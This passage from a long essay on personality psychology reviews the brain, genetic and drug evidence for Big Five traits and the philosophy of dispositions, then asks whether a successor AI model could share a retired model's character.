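| 25 | −0.35 to 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 116 | −0.13 to 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 1,107 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.03 |

With 25 people, a correlation must be at least eight times as large as the true one to be significant. About a quarter of the significant results would also have the wrong sign. If journals mostly publish significant results, the literature will contain many large associations that contradict each other, which is close to what Chen and Canli found.

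Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* that this problem is widespread in brain imaging. They drew samples of different sizes from datasets with nearly 50,000 participants in total. A typical study enrols only a couple of dozen, according to WashU's *For accuracy, brain studies of complex behavior require thousands of people*. The true associations were weaker than researchers had assumed, and small studies tended to miss them and report strong associations that were due to chance.

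Marek and his colleagues studied cognitive ability and psychiatric symptoms rather than the Big Five, so their estimates may not apply exactly to personality. But Avinun's results suggest that the associations with personality are no stronger, so we can put little weight on the 2010 findings. Those findings could still be partly right, since a study of 1,107 people can easily miss a correlation of 0.05. However, a correlation that weak would explain almost none of the differences in the trait.

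### Genes active in dopamine and serotonin neurons

Researchers can also test these mechanisms with DNA, without scanning anyone. Every cell in the body has nearly the same genes, but different types of cell use different ones. If people differ in extraversion because their dopamine neurons differ, variants linked to extraversion should be concentrated in the genes especially active in those neurons.

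Schwaba and colleagues tested this in their 2025 preprint, using the associations from their genome-wide study. For each type of brain cell, they took the genes that are more active in that type than in others, based on brain tissue from mice and deceased people. They then checked whether these genes were more strongly associated with each trait than other genes, a pattern geneticists call enrichment.

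Some types of dopamine and serotonin neuron were slightly enriched for some traits, but never among the most enriched neuron types. The researchers concluded that these neurons are too prominent in theories of personality. Genes active in the prefrontal cortex, by contrast, were enriched for every trait except agreeableness.

The researchers also ranked sets of genes by how enriched they were for each trait. The rankings were very similar across traits, with an average correlation of 0.72. Mostly different variants affect extraversion and conscientiousness, but both sets of variants seem to act through many of the same cell types. This counts against any theory that gives each trait its own chemical system.

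The test counts most strongly against the idea that common genetic differences affect extraversion mainly by changing the dopamine neurons themselves, and much less against other ways dopamine might affect extraversion. For instance, dopamine receptors are mostly on the cells that receive the signal, so variants that changed the receptors could show up as enrichment in those cells instead. DeYoung's hypothesis allows for effects through the receptors.

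Dopamine could also carry reward signals in everyone without causing the differences between people. Inherited differences might instead begin in the prefrontal cortex, where neurons influence dopamine neurons. The test also leaves out rare genetic variants and any effect of experience on the dopamine system.

The prefrontal result fits the idea that conscientiousness depends on planning and self-control, but the same result appeared for neuroticism, extraversion and openness, so it can't explain why the traits differ. The prefrontal cortex also contains many types of neuron and contributes to many abilities, so showing that variants act there narrows the search but doesn't identify a setting in DeYoung's sense.

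### Changing the brain

Even if researchers did find that extraverts have a larger orbitofrontal cortex, the correlation alone would not show why. The larger region might make people extraverted, years of socializing might have enlarged it, or a third factor, such as good health in childhood, might have produced both.

An experiment can separate them. If researchers give a drug to a random half of a group, the people who get it won't differ systematically from the rest beforehand. If their traits then change more, either the drug or chance caused the difference.

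Brain injuries are cruder, natural interventions. Phineas Gage's injury changed his character, but nobody measured his traits before the accident, and the iron rod destroyed a lot of tissue at once. Even a careful study of many patients would mainly show which regions a trait depends on. It wouldn't follow that differences in those regions explain why people differ in the trait.

Drugs are more selective. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) are antidepressants that make more serotonin available in the brain, and patients who take them often become less neurotic and more extraverted. Psychiatrists had mostly assumed that these changes were a by-product of recovery, because depressed people describe themselves as anxious and withdrawn and stop doing so when their mood improves.

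Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues tested this assumption in *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009), a study of 240 adults with moderate to severe depression. They randomly assigned 120 to the SSRI paroxetine, 60 to a placebo and 60 to cognitive therapy, and measured depression and the Big Five traits.

Depression scores fell by 1.2 standard deviations in patients on placebo. But their neuroticism fell by only 0.18 of a standard deviation and their extraversion rose by only 0.08, and neither change was statistically significant. If traits simply followed mood, they should have changed much more. Patients on paroxetine changed 6.8 times as much on neuroticism and 3.5 times as much on extraversion as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally.

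NIMH's *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness* adds that placebo patients could switch to paroxetine after eight weeks, and that the traits of those who switched then changed much more than they had on placebo. Among patients who responded to paroxetine, those whose neuroticism had fallen most were the least likely to relapse.

This is better evidence that brain chemistry affects traits than any of the scanning studies. However, the most striking comparison isn't fully randomised. Tang and his colleagues assigned treatments at random, but they couldn't assign how much each patient's depression would improve. People who recover on a placebo may differ from people who recover equally well on a drug, which could explain some of the difference in their traits. The patients also rated their own personalities, and some may have realised from side effects that they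 were taking the real drug.

The results only partly match CB5T. DeYoung links serotonin to stability, which includes low neuroticism, but he links extraversion to dopamine. Paroxetine changed both neuroticism and extraversion. Cognitive therapy did too, although its effect on neuroticism was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for improvement in depression. NIMH suggests that SSRIs might affect a third factor that underlies both personality and depression.

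A drug's effect also doesn't show why people differ. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. Similarly, raising serotonin might make Ruth less neurotic even if she and Ella had always had the same serotonin levels.

In trials with healthy people, recovery from depression can't explain changes in personality. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 80 people to four weeks of the SSRI escitalopram or a placebo. The participants had never had a psychiatric illness, but each had a parent or sibling with depression.

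Neuroticism scores on the NEO-PI-R fell by 3 points with the drug and rose by 1 with the placebo, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. On Eysenck's questionnaire, neuroticism fell by about 2 points in both groups. The trial therefore does not support the claim that SSRIs reduce neuroticism in healthy people, but it was too small to rule out a modest effect. The 4-point difference on the NEO-PI-R is about a fifth of the standard deviation among the participants, and the results are compatible with a true difference anywhere from roughly 9 points in the drug's favour to 1 point against it.

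Agreeableness and conscientiousness also rose a little with escitalopram and fell with the placebo. Neither difference was significant once the researchers corrected for the number of traits they tested. Still, all three traits that make up stability moved in the direction DeYoung would expect on the NEO-PI-R, so a larger and longer trial would be worth running.

Knorr and her colleagues also describe two earlier trials in healthy volunteers. In one, 26 people who took paroxetine for four weeks became more sociable and had fewer negative feelings than 25 who took a placebo. In the other, citalopram made people more self-directed, but the trial lasted two weeks and had only 20 participants. Changes over a few weeks are also hard to interpret, because a drug could improve mood for that long without altering a trait.

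Other drugs also change traits, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to serotonin in particular. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* reports that neuroticism fell and openness rose over six weeks in depressed patients, whether they received escitalopram or therapy with psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. Since every patient received one of the two treatments, comparing them before and after can't separate the effects of the drugs from those of recovery.

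The evidence for dopamine's role is mostly indirect. *The relationship between personality traits and Alzheimer's disease* mentions research in which people high in the assertive side of extraversion responded differently to a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, as DeYoung would predict. But the experimenters compared how people with different traits responded to the drug, which doesn't show that a lasting change in dopamine makes someone more extraverted.

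### Weak measures and distributed networks

DeYoung and other personality researchers have responded to the failed replications. In *Reproducible between-person brain-behavior associations do not always require thousands of individuals* (2022), they object that Marek and his colleagues generalised too far from their data, and worry that funders will turn down good studies with a few hundred people. *Beyond increasing sample sizes* (2025) accepts that most studies of individual differences need at least several hundred participants, but recommends designing studies to find stronger associations. One way is to choose brain measures that fit the theory. To test whether extraverts respond more to rewards, for example, researchers could scan people while they win money rather than measure their brain volume.

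This criticism of the structural studies is fair, because CB5T is about how brain systems respond, and a region's size is at best a rough guide to that. Avinun and her colleagues also think measures of brain function may be more informative.

Unreliable measures make things worse. The correlation that researchers observe is weaker than the true one, by a factor that depends on the reliability of both measures:

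observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of brain measure)

Suppose the true correlation between a trait and a brain feature is 0.30, the questionnaire's reliability is 0.80 and the brain measure's is 0.40. The observed correlation will be about 0.17, and researchers will need around 270 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If they improve the brain measure's reliability to 0.80, the observed correlation will rise to 0.24 and about 130 people will be enough.

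Another reply is that traits depend on networks spread across the brain, so no single region should matter much. In the University of Minnesota's *A Psychobiological Framework for Personality Psychology*, DeYoung describes the brain as "a large collection of interacting neural systems". Ruth and Joan became equally neurotic through different settings, so a scanning study might not find the same pattern in both.

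Suppose 100 unrelated settings contribute equally to neuroticism and together determine it completely. Each will correlate with the trait at only 0.10. With the less reliable measures above, the observed correlation falls to about 0.06, and researchers would need nearly 2,500 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given setting. Traits could therefore depend entirely on the brain even though researchers have failed to find a region for each one. That failure does count against theories in which one region or chemical accounts for a large share of a trait.

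If traits work like this, researchers should predict them better by combining many measures. In the example, each setting accounts for about 0.3 per cent of the differences in questionnaire scores, but all 100 together account for 32 per cent. Spisak, Bingel and Wager argue for this approach in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (2023). Researchers fit a model that uses the whole pattern across the brain, rather than testing each point separately, then check whether it predicts the scores of people whose data weren't used to build it.

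So far, such models have had limited success with the Big Five. Researchers have mostly used functional connectivity, which measures how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together while a person lies in the scanner. *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness to Experience* found openness to be the most predictable of the five traits. CB5T doesn't obviously explain why openness is easier to predict than extraversion or neuroticism, for which the theory proposes more definite mechanisms.

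Other work on connectivity has had the same trouble as the structural studies. An early study reported that each of the Big Five was associated with its own network, but *Personality reflection in the brain’s intrinsic functional architecture remains elusive* is more pessimistic. A more recent replication attempt, *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, doesn't deny that personality is linked to brain networks. But it urges caution, because people's results often change from one scan to the next and some apparent features of brain networks may be by-products of how researchers calculate them.

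A model could predict extraversion accurately from brain scans without identifying the mechanism behind the trait. The pattern it uses might result from an extravert's way of life, or reflect something unrelated to reward, such as how much people move in the scanner.

DeYoung can also reply that CB5T describes functions, such as responding to reward, and that a single chemical doesn't have to carry out a whole function. A thermostat's gain is real even though no single component contains it, and an engineer could change it by altering any of several parts. On this reading, the weak results for dopamine neurons are evidence against one guess about how the brain responds to reward, but extraverts may still respond to it more strongly.

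Chen and Canli note that the Big Five came from the words people use to describe each other, so there was never a strong reason to expect each dimension to match a separate biological system. They suggest that psychologists might eventually have to revise the dimensions in light of brain research, whereas DeYoung expects the five to correspond to real functions.

These replies are reasonable, but together they could protect CB5T from almost any result. If a brain region fails to predict a trait, supporters can appeal to a network, and if the network fails too, they can say that the scanner was too crude. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance which measure should track a setting and how strongly it should correlate with the trait. For extraversion, researchers could estimate each person's sensitivity to reward from several learning tasks, then randomly assign some people to a treatment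 meant to raise it for months. If their sensitivity rose but acquaintances who didn't know about the treatment saw no change in their extraversion, that would be strong evidence against CB5T's central claim about the trait.

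## Whether a real trait needs a mechanism beneath it

Researchers have not yet established a brain mechanism for any of the Big Five. Whether this is a problem for trait realism depends on what a trait must be to cause behaviour. People could rightly say that a vase broke because it was fragile long before anyone knew about molecules, so perhaps we can say that Anna talks to strangers because she is extraverted without knowing anything about her brain. Some psychologists have long objected that explanations like this are empty.

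### Explaining aggression by aggressiveness

Suppose Frank shouts at waiters, quarrels with his neighbours and one day throws a chair at a colleague. We conclude that he has an aggressive trait. If we then say he threw the chair because of that trait, we have redescribed his behaviour without identifying a cause, since all we know about the trait so far is that people who have it do things like throwing chairs.

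Boag (2011), in *Explanation in personality psychology*, criticizes Five-Factor Theory for using the name of a kind of event as if it explained the event. The psychologist J. R. Maze called this habit "verbal magic" in 1954. Boag borrows an example from the psychologist Michael Howe, in which a factory owner says that his factory makes more goods than someone else's because it is more productive. Medieval philosophers did the same when they said that the heart beats because it has a "pulsific faculty". B. F. Skinner thought such explanations dangerous because people who believe they have found a cause stop looking for one.

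Boag starts from David Hume's principle that a cause must come before its effect and be distinct from it. He takes "distinct" to mean that we can describe the cause by properties it has regardless of what it produces. For example, a biologist can describe a virus's shape and genes without mentioning fever. Frank's aggressive trait fails this test if all we can say about it is that it makes him aggressive.

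### McCrae and Costa's defence

McCrae and Costa (1995), in *Trait explanations in personality psychology*, accept that a summary of behaviour can't explain that same behaviour, so they use "trait" to mean an underlying cause. In their account, traits are basic dispositions that, together with outside influences, help produce a person's habits, attitudes and skills. McCrae and Costa distinguish the dimension on which people differ from the property of an individual that accounts for that person's place on it, and only the property is meant to explain anything.

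In a passage that Boag quotes, they concede that explaining aggressive behaviour by a trait of aggressiveness might be circular if we knew nothing else. They argue that the explanation becomes useful when it has "surplus meaning", so that we can infer things we haven't observed. If we call Frank aggressive because of how he treats waiters and neighbours, we can predict that he will also drive aggressively and that he will be about as aggressive in twenty years. We may also recognise his aggression in a new form, such as a cruel wedding speech.

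This answers the crudest version of the objection, because a claim that could be false does more than repeat the evidence. Some trait words group behaviours that barely go together. *Which personality traits are real*, a forum post reporting a survey, tested "easy-going" and found that the behaviours people file under the word correlated at about 0.06. Being easy-going in one way would then account for less than half a per cent of the differences in another. If aggressive acts were as loosely connected, we would be wrong to explain the chair by a general trait.

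Boag replies that prediction isn't explanation. Someone who has seen Frank do A, B and C may be able to predict D without knowing what produces all four, just as a sailor can predict a storm from a falling barometer. Boag is right, and a tally of Frank's past acts alone would also support the prediction. Boag wants information about what the trait is, beyond what it does.

### A tendency to do what?

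McCrae and Costa call traits tendencies, which Boag thinks reveals a problem with their account. A tendency is always a tendency to do something. "John tends to gossip" relates John to gossiping without specifying what about John makes him gossip. Boag compares having a tendency with being different. A person can only be different from someone else, so it would be a mistake to look inside him for his difference. Psychologists who treat a tendency as a thing inside someone make the same mistake, which philosophers call reification.

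Boag treats fragility the same way. To call a glass fragile is to say how it would respond to a blow, whereas we could describe its molecular structure even if the glass never broke. Once the structure and the blow explain why the glass broke, Boag thinks "fragile" adds nothing to the explanation, though the word still helps us predict what will happen to other glasses.

So Boag looks to McCrae and Costa for the property that corresponds to the molecular structure. They say that a trait has a biological basis but isn't a brain structure, and that it isn't a motive, a belief or an attitude, or even a lasting pattern of these. They place it deeper than all of them, where we can only infer it from what people do and experience. Boag objects that there could never be independent evidence for such a thing, which puts it on a level with the soul.

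He doesn't deny that people have lasting inner characteristics that affect how they behave. He thinks Eysenck's theory has the right form, because experimenters can measure arousal without observing the sociable behaviour it is meant to explain. But in that theory arousal is the explanation, and "extraversion" is a name for the behaviour that needs to be explained. A ground needn't be physiological. Frank may have thrown the chair because he believes that people look down on him and wants them to fear him. He might reveal both the belief and the desire in conversation, so they could be identified without seeing him throw anything. *Personality dynamics, motivation, and the logic of explanation* (2018) suggests attachment theory, which concerns people's bonds with those close to them, as a possible foundation for explanations of this kind. McCrae and Costa can't use such explanations to say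 what a trait is, because they class beliefs and desires as characteristic adaptations.

Boag goes too far when he says that independent evidence is impossible. Before anyone has seen a baby behave, a geneticist could calculate its polygenic score for extraversion from a blood sample, and the score would very weakly predict how extraverted the child will become. However, researchers build these scores by correlating DNA with questionnaire answers, and a score doesn't describe the trait or explain how it works. The evidence shows that something inherited contributes to extraversion, but it doesn't provide the description that Boag asks McCrae and Costa for.

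### Ryle's conditional statements

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle would have said that a trait needs no underlying mechanism. In 1949 he argued that to ascribe a disposition is to make a conditional statement. Sugar is soluble if it would dissolve in water, and Frank is aggressive if he would lash out when someone crossed him. Petersson (1999) explains that, on Ryle's view, when we say that people want something, we are only predicting what they would do in hypothetical circumstances, and not claiming anything about their inner states.

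Rudolf Carnap's earlier proposal shows why the word "would" matters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, his rule was that if you put a thing in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This doesn't settle whether a lump of sugar is soluble if it never gets wet. Nor would a similar rule for traits settle whether Anna is sociable during her winter alone in the weather station. Ryle's version covers both cases because it concerns what would happen if the sugar were put in water or Anna had company.

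Ryle escapes the charge of circularity only by giving up the claim that dispositions are inner causes, which a trait realist can't do. His analysis also has trouble with an example from the philosopher C. B. Martin. A dead electrical wire is attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live at that instant. By Ryle's test the wire is live, because it would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, even though it is dead. A human version could be a placid man whose enemy is waiting to slip him a rage-inducing drug the moment anyone starts to insult him. The man would lash out if someone insulted him, even though he isn't aggressive.

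David Lewis proposed that a thing has a disposition only if it has some intrinsic property that, if kept for long enough, would combine with the trigger to cause the response. This definition deals with Martin's case because it requires a ground for the disposition, and neither the dead wire nor the placid man has one. Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi, would rather keep the simple conditional. They say that the wire really is disposed to conduct electricity, though only while the device is attached. Their view is consistent, but it implies that the placid man is disposed to lash out while his enemy is nearby, and hardly anyone would call that a personality trait.

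### Is a disposition the same thing as its ground?

The philosopher J. L. Mackie, whom Boag cites in support, held that to call glass fragile is to say that something about it would help to make it break, without saying what. Alston's account of traits is similar. He thought that ascribing a disposition to a person implies that something fairly stable in the person is responsible. McCrae and Costa say they follow Alston. But as Boag points out, Alston also wrote that dispositions can't be "fundamental features of persons", and McCrae and Costa need traits to be something very like fundamental features.

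If Mackie is right, a trait explanation gives us only a little information. When we attribute the chair incident to Frank's aggressiveness, we locate the cause in Frank rather than in an exceptionally vicious insult or a bad reaction to his medication, and we could be wrong about that. Even Molière's joke about the man who explains that opium puts people to sleep by its "dormitive virtue" is a little unfair, because that explanation rules out boredom as the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that such a statement tells us only a little, if anything. A little information is enough to avoid circularity, but the explanation is still incomplete.

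David Armstrong went further and identified the disposition with its ground. He argued that fragility is by definition whatever property makes a thing break when struck. In a glass, that property is a certain molecular structure, so the glass's fragility is that structure. This would suit a trait realist, because if Anna's extraversion is a state of her brain, it can cause her to talk to strangers in the same way as any other brain state can.

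The best-known case against him is in Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's *Three theses about dispositions* (1982). They agree that every disposition has a ground. In a world where earlier events fix later ones, a struck glass is either bound to break or bound not to. If it is bound not to, it isn't fragile. If it is bound to break, some condition in the glass, together with the blow, is sufficient for the breaking, and that condition is the ground. They extend the claim to dispositions that only make a response likely. This matters for personality because an extravert is likely to talk to a stranger on a train but may prefer to read.

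Prior and Jackson deny, however, that a disposition is the same thing as its ground, because different things can be fragile for different reasons. Of the two anxious women in the discussion of Cybernetic Big Five Theory, Ruth is neurotic because of her low threshold, and Joan because she doubles every mismatch. If neuroticism were identical to both Ruth's low threshold and Joan's doubling, the threshold and the doubling would have to be the same thing, and they aren't. Prior and Jackson therefore treat a disposition as the property of having some property or other that causes the characteristic response.

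Prior and colleagues therefore accept the awkward conclusion that dispositions never cause anything. If Ruth's low threshold and the landlord's bad news are together enough to make her put off the next call, her neuroticism does not help to cause the delay. If Prior and colleagues are right, trait realism is false as it stands, because it holds that traits help to cause behaviour.

Philosophers have several replies to this argument. Stephen Mumford agrees that neuroticism in general isn't any one setting, but holds that Ruth's own neuroticism is her low threshold and Joan's is her doubling, so each can be a cause. Prior objects that it is unclear what "Ruth's own neuroticism" could mean if it differs from the property she shares with Joan. Jonathan Schaffer disputes the assumption that one sufficient cause excludes another. When a big round rock smashes a window, each half might have been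 enough to smash it, and we don't conclude that one half did nothing.

Stephen Yablo argues, more usefully for psychology, that a mental event can be a better candidate for the cause than its physical basis. Ruth would still have put off the call if she had had Joan's settings, but if she hadn't been neurotic at all, she would have rung the next landlord, as Ella did. Her readiness to respond defensively therefore made the difference, whichever setting produced it. If we want to know what to change in order to change Ruth's behaviour, the trait is a good answer, though a doctor who wanted to know how to change it would still have to find the setting. *Resurrecting the explanatory status of traits* also rejects the choice between reducing traits to material causes and admitting that they explain nothing.

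### Dispositions with nothing beneath them

Other philosophers think that some dispositions have no separate ground at all, though this is still disputed. Their favourite example is the electron, whose negative charge is a disposition to repel other negative charges and attract positive ones. Experiments have found no parts inside an electron, so it seems to have no structure to play the role that molecules play in glass. Neil Williams replies that an electron might have a ground that doesn't consist of parts. He argues that physicists describe electrons purely by their dispositions because the only way to study them is to "poke and prod" them and watch how they react.

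It bears on Boag's argument whichever side is right. Physicists explain why two electrons fly apart by citing their charge, and all they can tell us about charge is how charged things behave. By Boag's rule this would be verbal magic, so the rule must be too strict. Even the line between what a thing is and what it would do is hard to draw. D. H. Mellor pointed out that if a figure is triangular, anyone who counted its corners correctly would get three, so a plain geometrical property seems to carry a conditional with it too. (His critics have found odd cases in which it doesn't.)

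Charge explains an electron's behaviour well because a single quantity fixes how the electron will respond in many circumstances. If the distance between two electrons halves, for instance, the force between them quadruples. Philosophers call a disposition with many pairs of trigger and response "multi-track". Extraversion is also multi-track, since it covers parties, phone calls and job interviews, so McCrae and Costa were looking for the right kind of defence when they appealed to new predictions. But personality psychology has nothing like the law for charge. Questionnaire answers about the same Big Five trait are only weakly correlated, so the responses that make up a trait could easily have separate causes.

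Groundless dispositions don't help trait psychologists in any other way, because people, unlike electrons, have parts. If Anna's sociability had no ground, there could be another person with the same brain, memories and surroundings who was not sociable, and nobody in this debate believes that.

### McCrae and Costa's Martians

McCrae and Costa make clear in the 1995 paper that they don't identify traits with anything in the nervous system. Traits, they write, "might in principle be found in Martians" whose nervous systems are entirely different from ours. Boag sets out their two reasons. The empirical reason is that many biological processes may contribute to the same trait, and these need not be the same in any two people. A search for the single structure behind a trait would therefore resemble the phrenologists' search for bumps on the skull. The logical reason is that a tendency isn't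 the sort of thing one can find among neurons, so if openness is a tendency to seek out novelty and complexity, no brain scan or dissection would reveal it.

McCrae and Costa give biology a more exclusive role than any other major theory of traits does, but they can hold that human traits come from human biology without making human biology part of what a trait is. Marsh and Boag (2013), in *Evolutionary and differential psychology*, use the example of an alarm clock that nobody can open. It must contain something that keeps time, but we can't tell from outside which mechanism it has, because any mechanism that kept time would produce the same lights and sounds. Someone could similarly believe that all the clocks in a shop run on quartz, and that only a change to the quartz will alter their speed, without thinking that a clock has to contain quartz.

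McCrae and Costa still require more than behaviour. They distinguish the trait from the pattern of behaviour and see no necessary proportion between the two. On their account, a Martian who chatted to everyone because he was under orders to gather information would not be extraverted, any more than the shy salesman is. He would need the underlying tendency. They don't explain how we could tell whether he had it, and they say so little about what the tendency consists of that it is hard to see how they could. Anyone applying their theory to an AI model will face the same problem.

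Five-Factor Theory faces a further difficulty, which McCrae and Costa don't discuss. If Martians were all born alike, became sociable or reserved through experience, and then stayed that way for life, their sociability would be as broad and lasting as Anna's. But because they acquired it, it would be a characteristic adaptation and not a trait under Five-Factor Theory's definitions. McCrae and Costa could accept that, but then the origin of a tendency would be part of what makes it a trait. The more natural conclusion is that an inborn origin is something they claim to have discovered about human traits. In that case, evidence that experience shapes traits would refute their theory of where traits come from without making the traits any less real.

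### Some ground

Someone who says that trait realism depends on mechanisms might mean only that every trait has some ground, that each trait has a single, unified ground, or that everyone with the trait has the same kind of ground. The human evidence is very different for these three claims, so they are best considered separately.

Traits almost certainly have some underlying basis. If Frank and a calmer man respond differently to the same insult, repeatedly and in many settings, there must be some difference between them. The DNA comparisons of siblings and the paroxetine trial make it hard to explain such differences by people's surroundings alone.

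But the claim is so weak that it gives little support to the Big Five in particular, since divorce and churchgoing also have grounds, in the sense that people differ in ways that make them more or less likely to divorce or attend church. The ground may also lie partly outside the person. Sydney Shoemaker's example is his front-door key, which would lose its disposition to open the door if he changed the lock, even though the key itself stayed the same. Jennifer McKitrick adds vulnerability and visibility, which also depend on a thing's surroundings. Popularity is plainly like this. Sociability could be partly like this too, if a man starts conversations readily because he is handsome and strangers have always been pleased to talk to him. He would still be sociable, but a full explanation would have to include how strangers respond to him.

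### One ground for each trait

The claim that each trait has a single underlying basis is much riskier. Twin studies give it mixed support, and a network of habits that reinforce each other could produce the same correlations without a common cause. van Bork and colleagues mention that McCrae himself proposed a model in 2015 in which traits are unions of "semi-autonomous" parts, which is very different from a single deep tendency that makes a person talkative, cheerful and fond of parties.

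The basis of a trait can have a single function without being a single part of the brain, as sensitivity to reward does in DeYoung's account of extraversion. Brain studies have found evidence against a single region or chemical for each trait, but they have hardly tested whether a trait depends on a single quantity like sensitivity to reward.

Trait realism doesn't obviously require a mechanism beneath each trait. Macmillan's *Trait Theory*, part of a psychology textbook, explains the realist view by comparing traits with height. In its comparison, one man wears extra-long sleeves and bumps his head on doorways because he is tall, just as another runs errands for people and avoids arguments because he is agreeable. Height is the sum of the lengths of the legs, trunk, neck and head, and thousands of genetic variants affect it. It still causes bumped heads, because whether a man fits under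 a doorway depends on the total. The sleeves are a worse example, because he needs them for his long arms, and his height is only correlated with his arm length.

But a total can't explain why its parts go together, and McCrae and Costa want traits to explain this. Their kind of realism therefore needs a unified ground, at least at the psychological level.

The comparison with height also shows how far Boag is right. We can measure a man's height with a tape measure, without relying on effects such as his bumping his head. For agreeableness, we have only his behaviour and what he and his friends say about it. That makes it much harder to show that agreeableness is a cause, but it doesn't show that agreeableness isn't one, since height would cause bumped heads even if nobody had a way to measure it.

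### The same ground in everyone

Human genetics gives some reason to doubt that a trait has the same kind of basis in everyone who has it. Suppose 20 variants each make people more extraverted by the same small amount, and each person either carries a variant or doesn't. There are 184,756 ways to carry exactly ten of them, and all give the same polygenic score. Two people with randomly chosen combinations of ten would share only five variants on average. Real traits involve thousands of variants, so people with equal scores can be genetically very different.

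This doesn't settle the matter, because different variants could all act on the same mechanism. The variants linked to personality do seem to act through many of the same types of brain cell. To find out whether Ruth and Joan are typical, researchers would have to measure several candidate settings in each member of a large sample and see whether people with equal neuroticism scores fell into distinct groups. Questionnaire scores can't show this, and neither can the correlation between a single brain measure and the trait across a whole sample.

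A difference in mechanism would matter a good deal for treatment but much less for realism. A drug that raised the threshold for defensive responses might help Ruth more than Joan, whose threshold is already high. But two panes of glass don't become less fragile when we learn that they break for different reasons. McCrae and Costa have done as much as anyone to defend trait realism, yet they would not be trait realists if it required a shared mechanism.

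### What trait psychologists assume

Psychologists who use the Big Five disagree on how much to assume about causes. Boag notes that several advocates of the five factors regard them as a description and make no claim about causes. DeYoung (2014), by contrast, holds that an adequate theory of personality must be causal, and that a "grand" theory must also be "mechanistic" and explain what makes the components of personality function as they do. Corr and Matthews (2020) list the choice between a summary and a causal view of traits among the field's unsolved problems, and call the nature of traits "still largely mysterious".

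| Account of traits | Does a trait need some ground? | Is there one ground for each trait? | Is it the same in everyone who has the trait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buss and Craik | No, a trait is a tally of acts | No | No |
| Alston | Yes, something fairly stable in the person | Left open | Left open |
| Allport | Yes, a "neuropsychic structure" | Yes | No, the real units are peculiar to each person |
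| Eysenck | Yes, biological | Yes, arousal in the case of extraversion | Yes |
| McCrae and Costa | Yes, a basic tendency | One tendency, but many biological processes | No |
| DeYoung | Yes, the settings of goal-seeking mechanisms | One main function, but many settings | The mechanisms are, the settings need not be |
| Cramer and colleagues | Yes, for the separate habits and feelings | No, the parts affect each other | Not required |

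Of these, only Eysenck's theory depends on all three claims, and it fared worst in laboratory tests. Most of the others require traits to have some underlying basis but leave fairly open what that basis is.

Researchers have often assumed more in practice than their theories require. A study that scans a thousand people for a brain region whose size rises with extraversion can succeed only if many of the extraverts owe their extraversion to the same region. If Anna is sociable for one reason and her brother for another, averaging over people like them will obscure both causes, however large the sample.

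## What this means for judging the character of an AI model

When OpenAI tried to retire the language model GPT-4o, some users objected that they were losing something warmer and more familiar than its replacement, and the company restored access. Loi (2026) suggests in *This Is So Claude!* that such users may care about a recognisable character and not only a particular piece of software. A company in this position might train the new model to show the old one's character, and would then need a way to tell whether it had succeeded.

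On a dispositional criterion, two systems have the same character if they would respond alike across conditions. A mechanistic criterion also requires their responses to come from the same kind of inner process. The human debate about traits seems to favour the mechanistic criterion:

1. Human traits are real because they have a ground.
2. The dispositional criterion ignores grounds.
3. So the dispositional criterion leaves out what makes a character real.
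4. So a new model could respond exactly as the old one would and still lack its character.

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large amount of text (pretraining), then train it further to answer users as a helpful assistant (post-training). What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

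### Which kind of ground the argument needs

The first premise could mean that a trait needs some basis, that it needs a single basis of its own, or that it needs the same kind of basis in everyone who has it.

The premise is very plausible if it requires only that a trait have some ground, but the new model meets that requirement. Suppose the model keeps explaining things calmly when another network, given the same text and settings, gives curt replies. The two networks must differ in their weights or design, and that difference is part of the ground of the new model's patience. The dispositional criterion doesn't specify what the ground must be, but any trained network that satisfies it must have one.

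Part of the basis of a model's character may lie outside its weights. A company can make the same model patient or curt by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further, arguing that a character isn't intrinsic to any one model, because a user and one or more models sustain it together. So a fair comparison has to specify the system prompt as well as the model, and include many kinds of user.

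The argument could work if a trait needs the same kind of basis in everyone, since the new model may produce its answers in a different way. But people don't meet that standard. Two people with equal extraversion scores carry different sets of DNA variants. McCrae and Costa were even willing to attribute traits to Martians. Anyone who requires the same mechanism in two models, but not in Anna and her brother, has to explain why models should be treated differently.

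The remaining requirement is that each trait have a single underlying basis. Whether a model's patience has one is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to study similar questions about other traits. Even without one, its patience could still be real, just as height is real although it is the sum of several lengths. The argument therefore fails as it stands, because its first premise is plausible only in a version too weak to support the conclusion.

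### Whether the pattern is enough

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional account of belief by comparing beliefs with personality traits. He holds that being an extravert just means being disposed to act, feel and think in ways characteristic of extraverts. Extraverts have brains that produce this pattern, but on his view a being with the same pattern and a radically different brain would be exactly as extraverted.

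Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Fundamental Argument for Dispositionalism about Belief* (2023) gives the main argument. Suppose that believing required not only certain dispositions but also some Feature X, such as a particular neural structure. If each can exist without the other, we can imagine one alien who has all the dispositions but lacks Feature X, and another who has Feature X but lacks the dispositions. He thinks we would, and should, attribute the belief only to the first. The argument works at least as well for patience. If researchers found a "patience circuit" in a model that snapped at everyone, we would conclude that they had misnamed the circuit.

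He also has a practical argument. If we used "belief" only for people with our mental architecture and coined "schmelief" for those with the same dispositions but a different architecture, we would soon want a third word for what the two groups share. That word would be more useful than the other two for most purposes.

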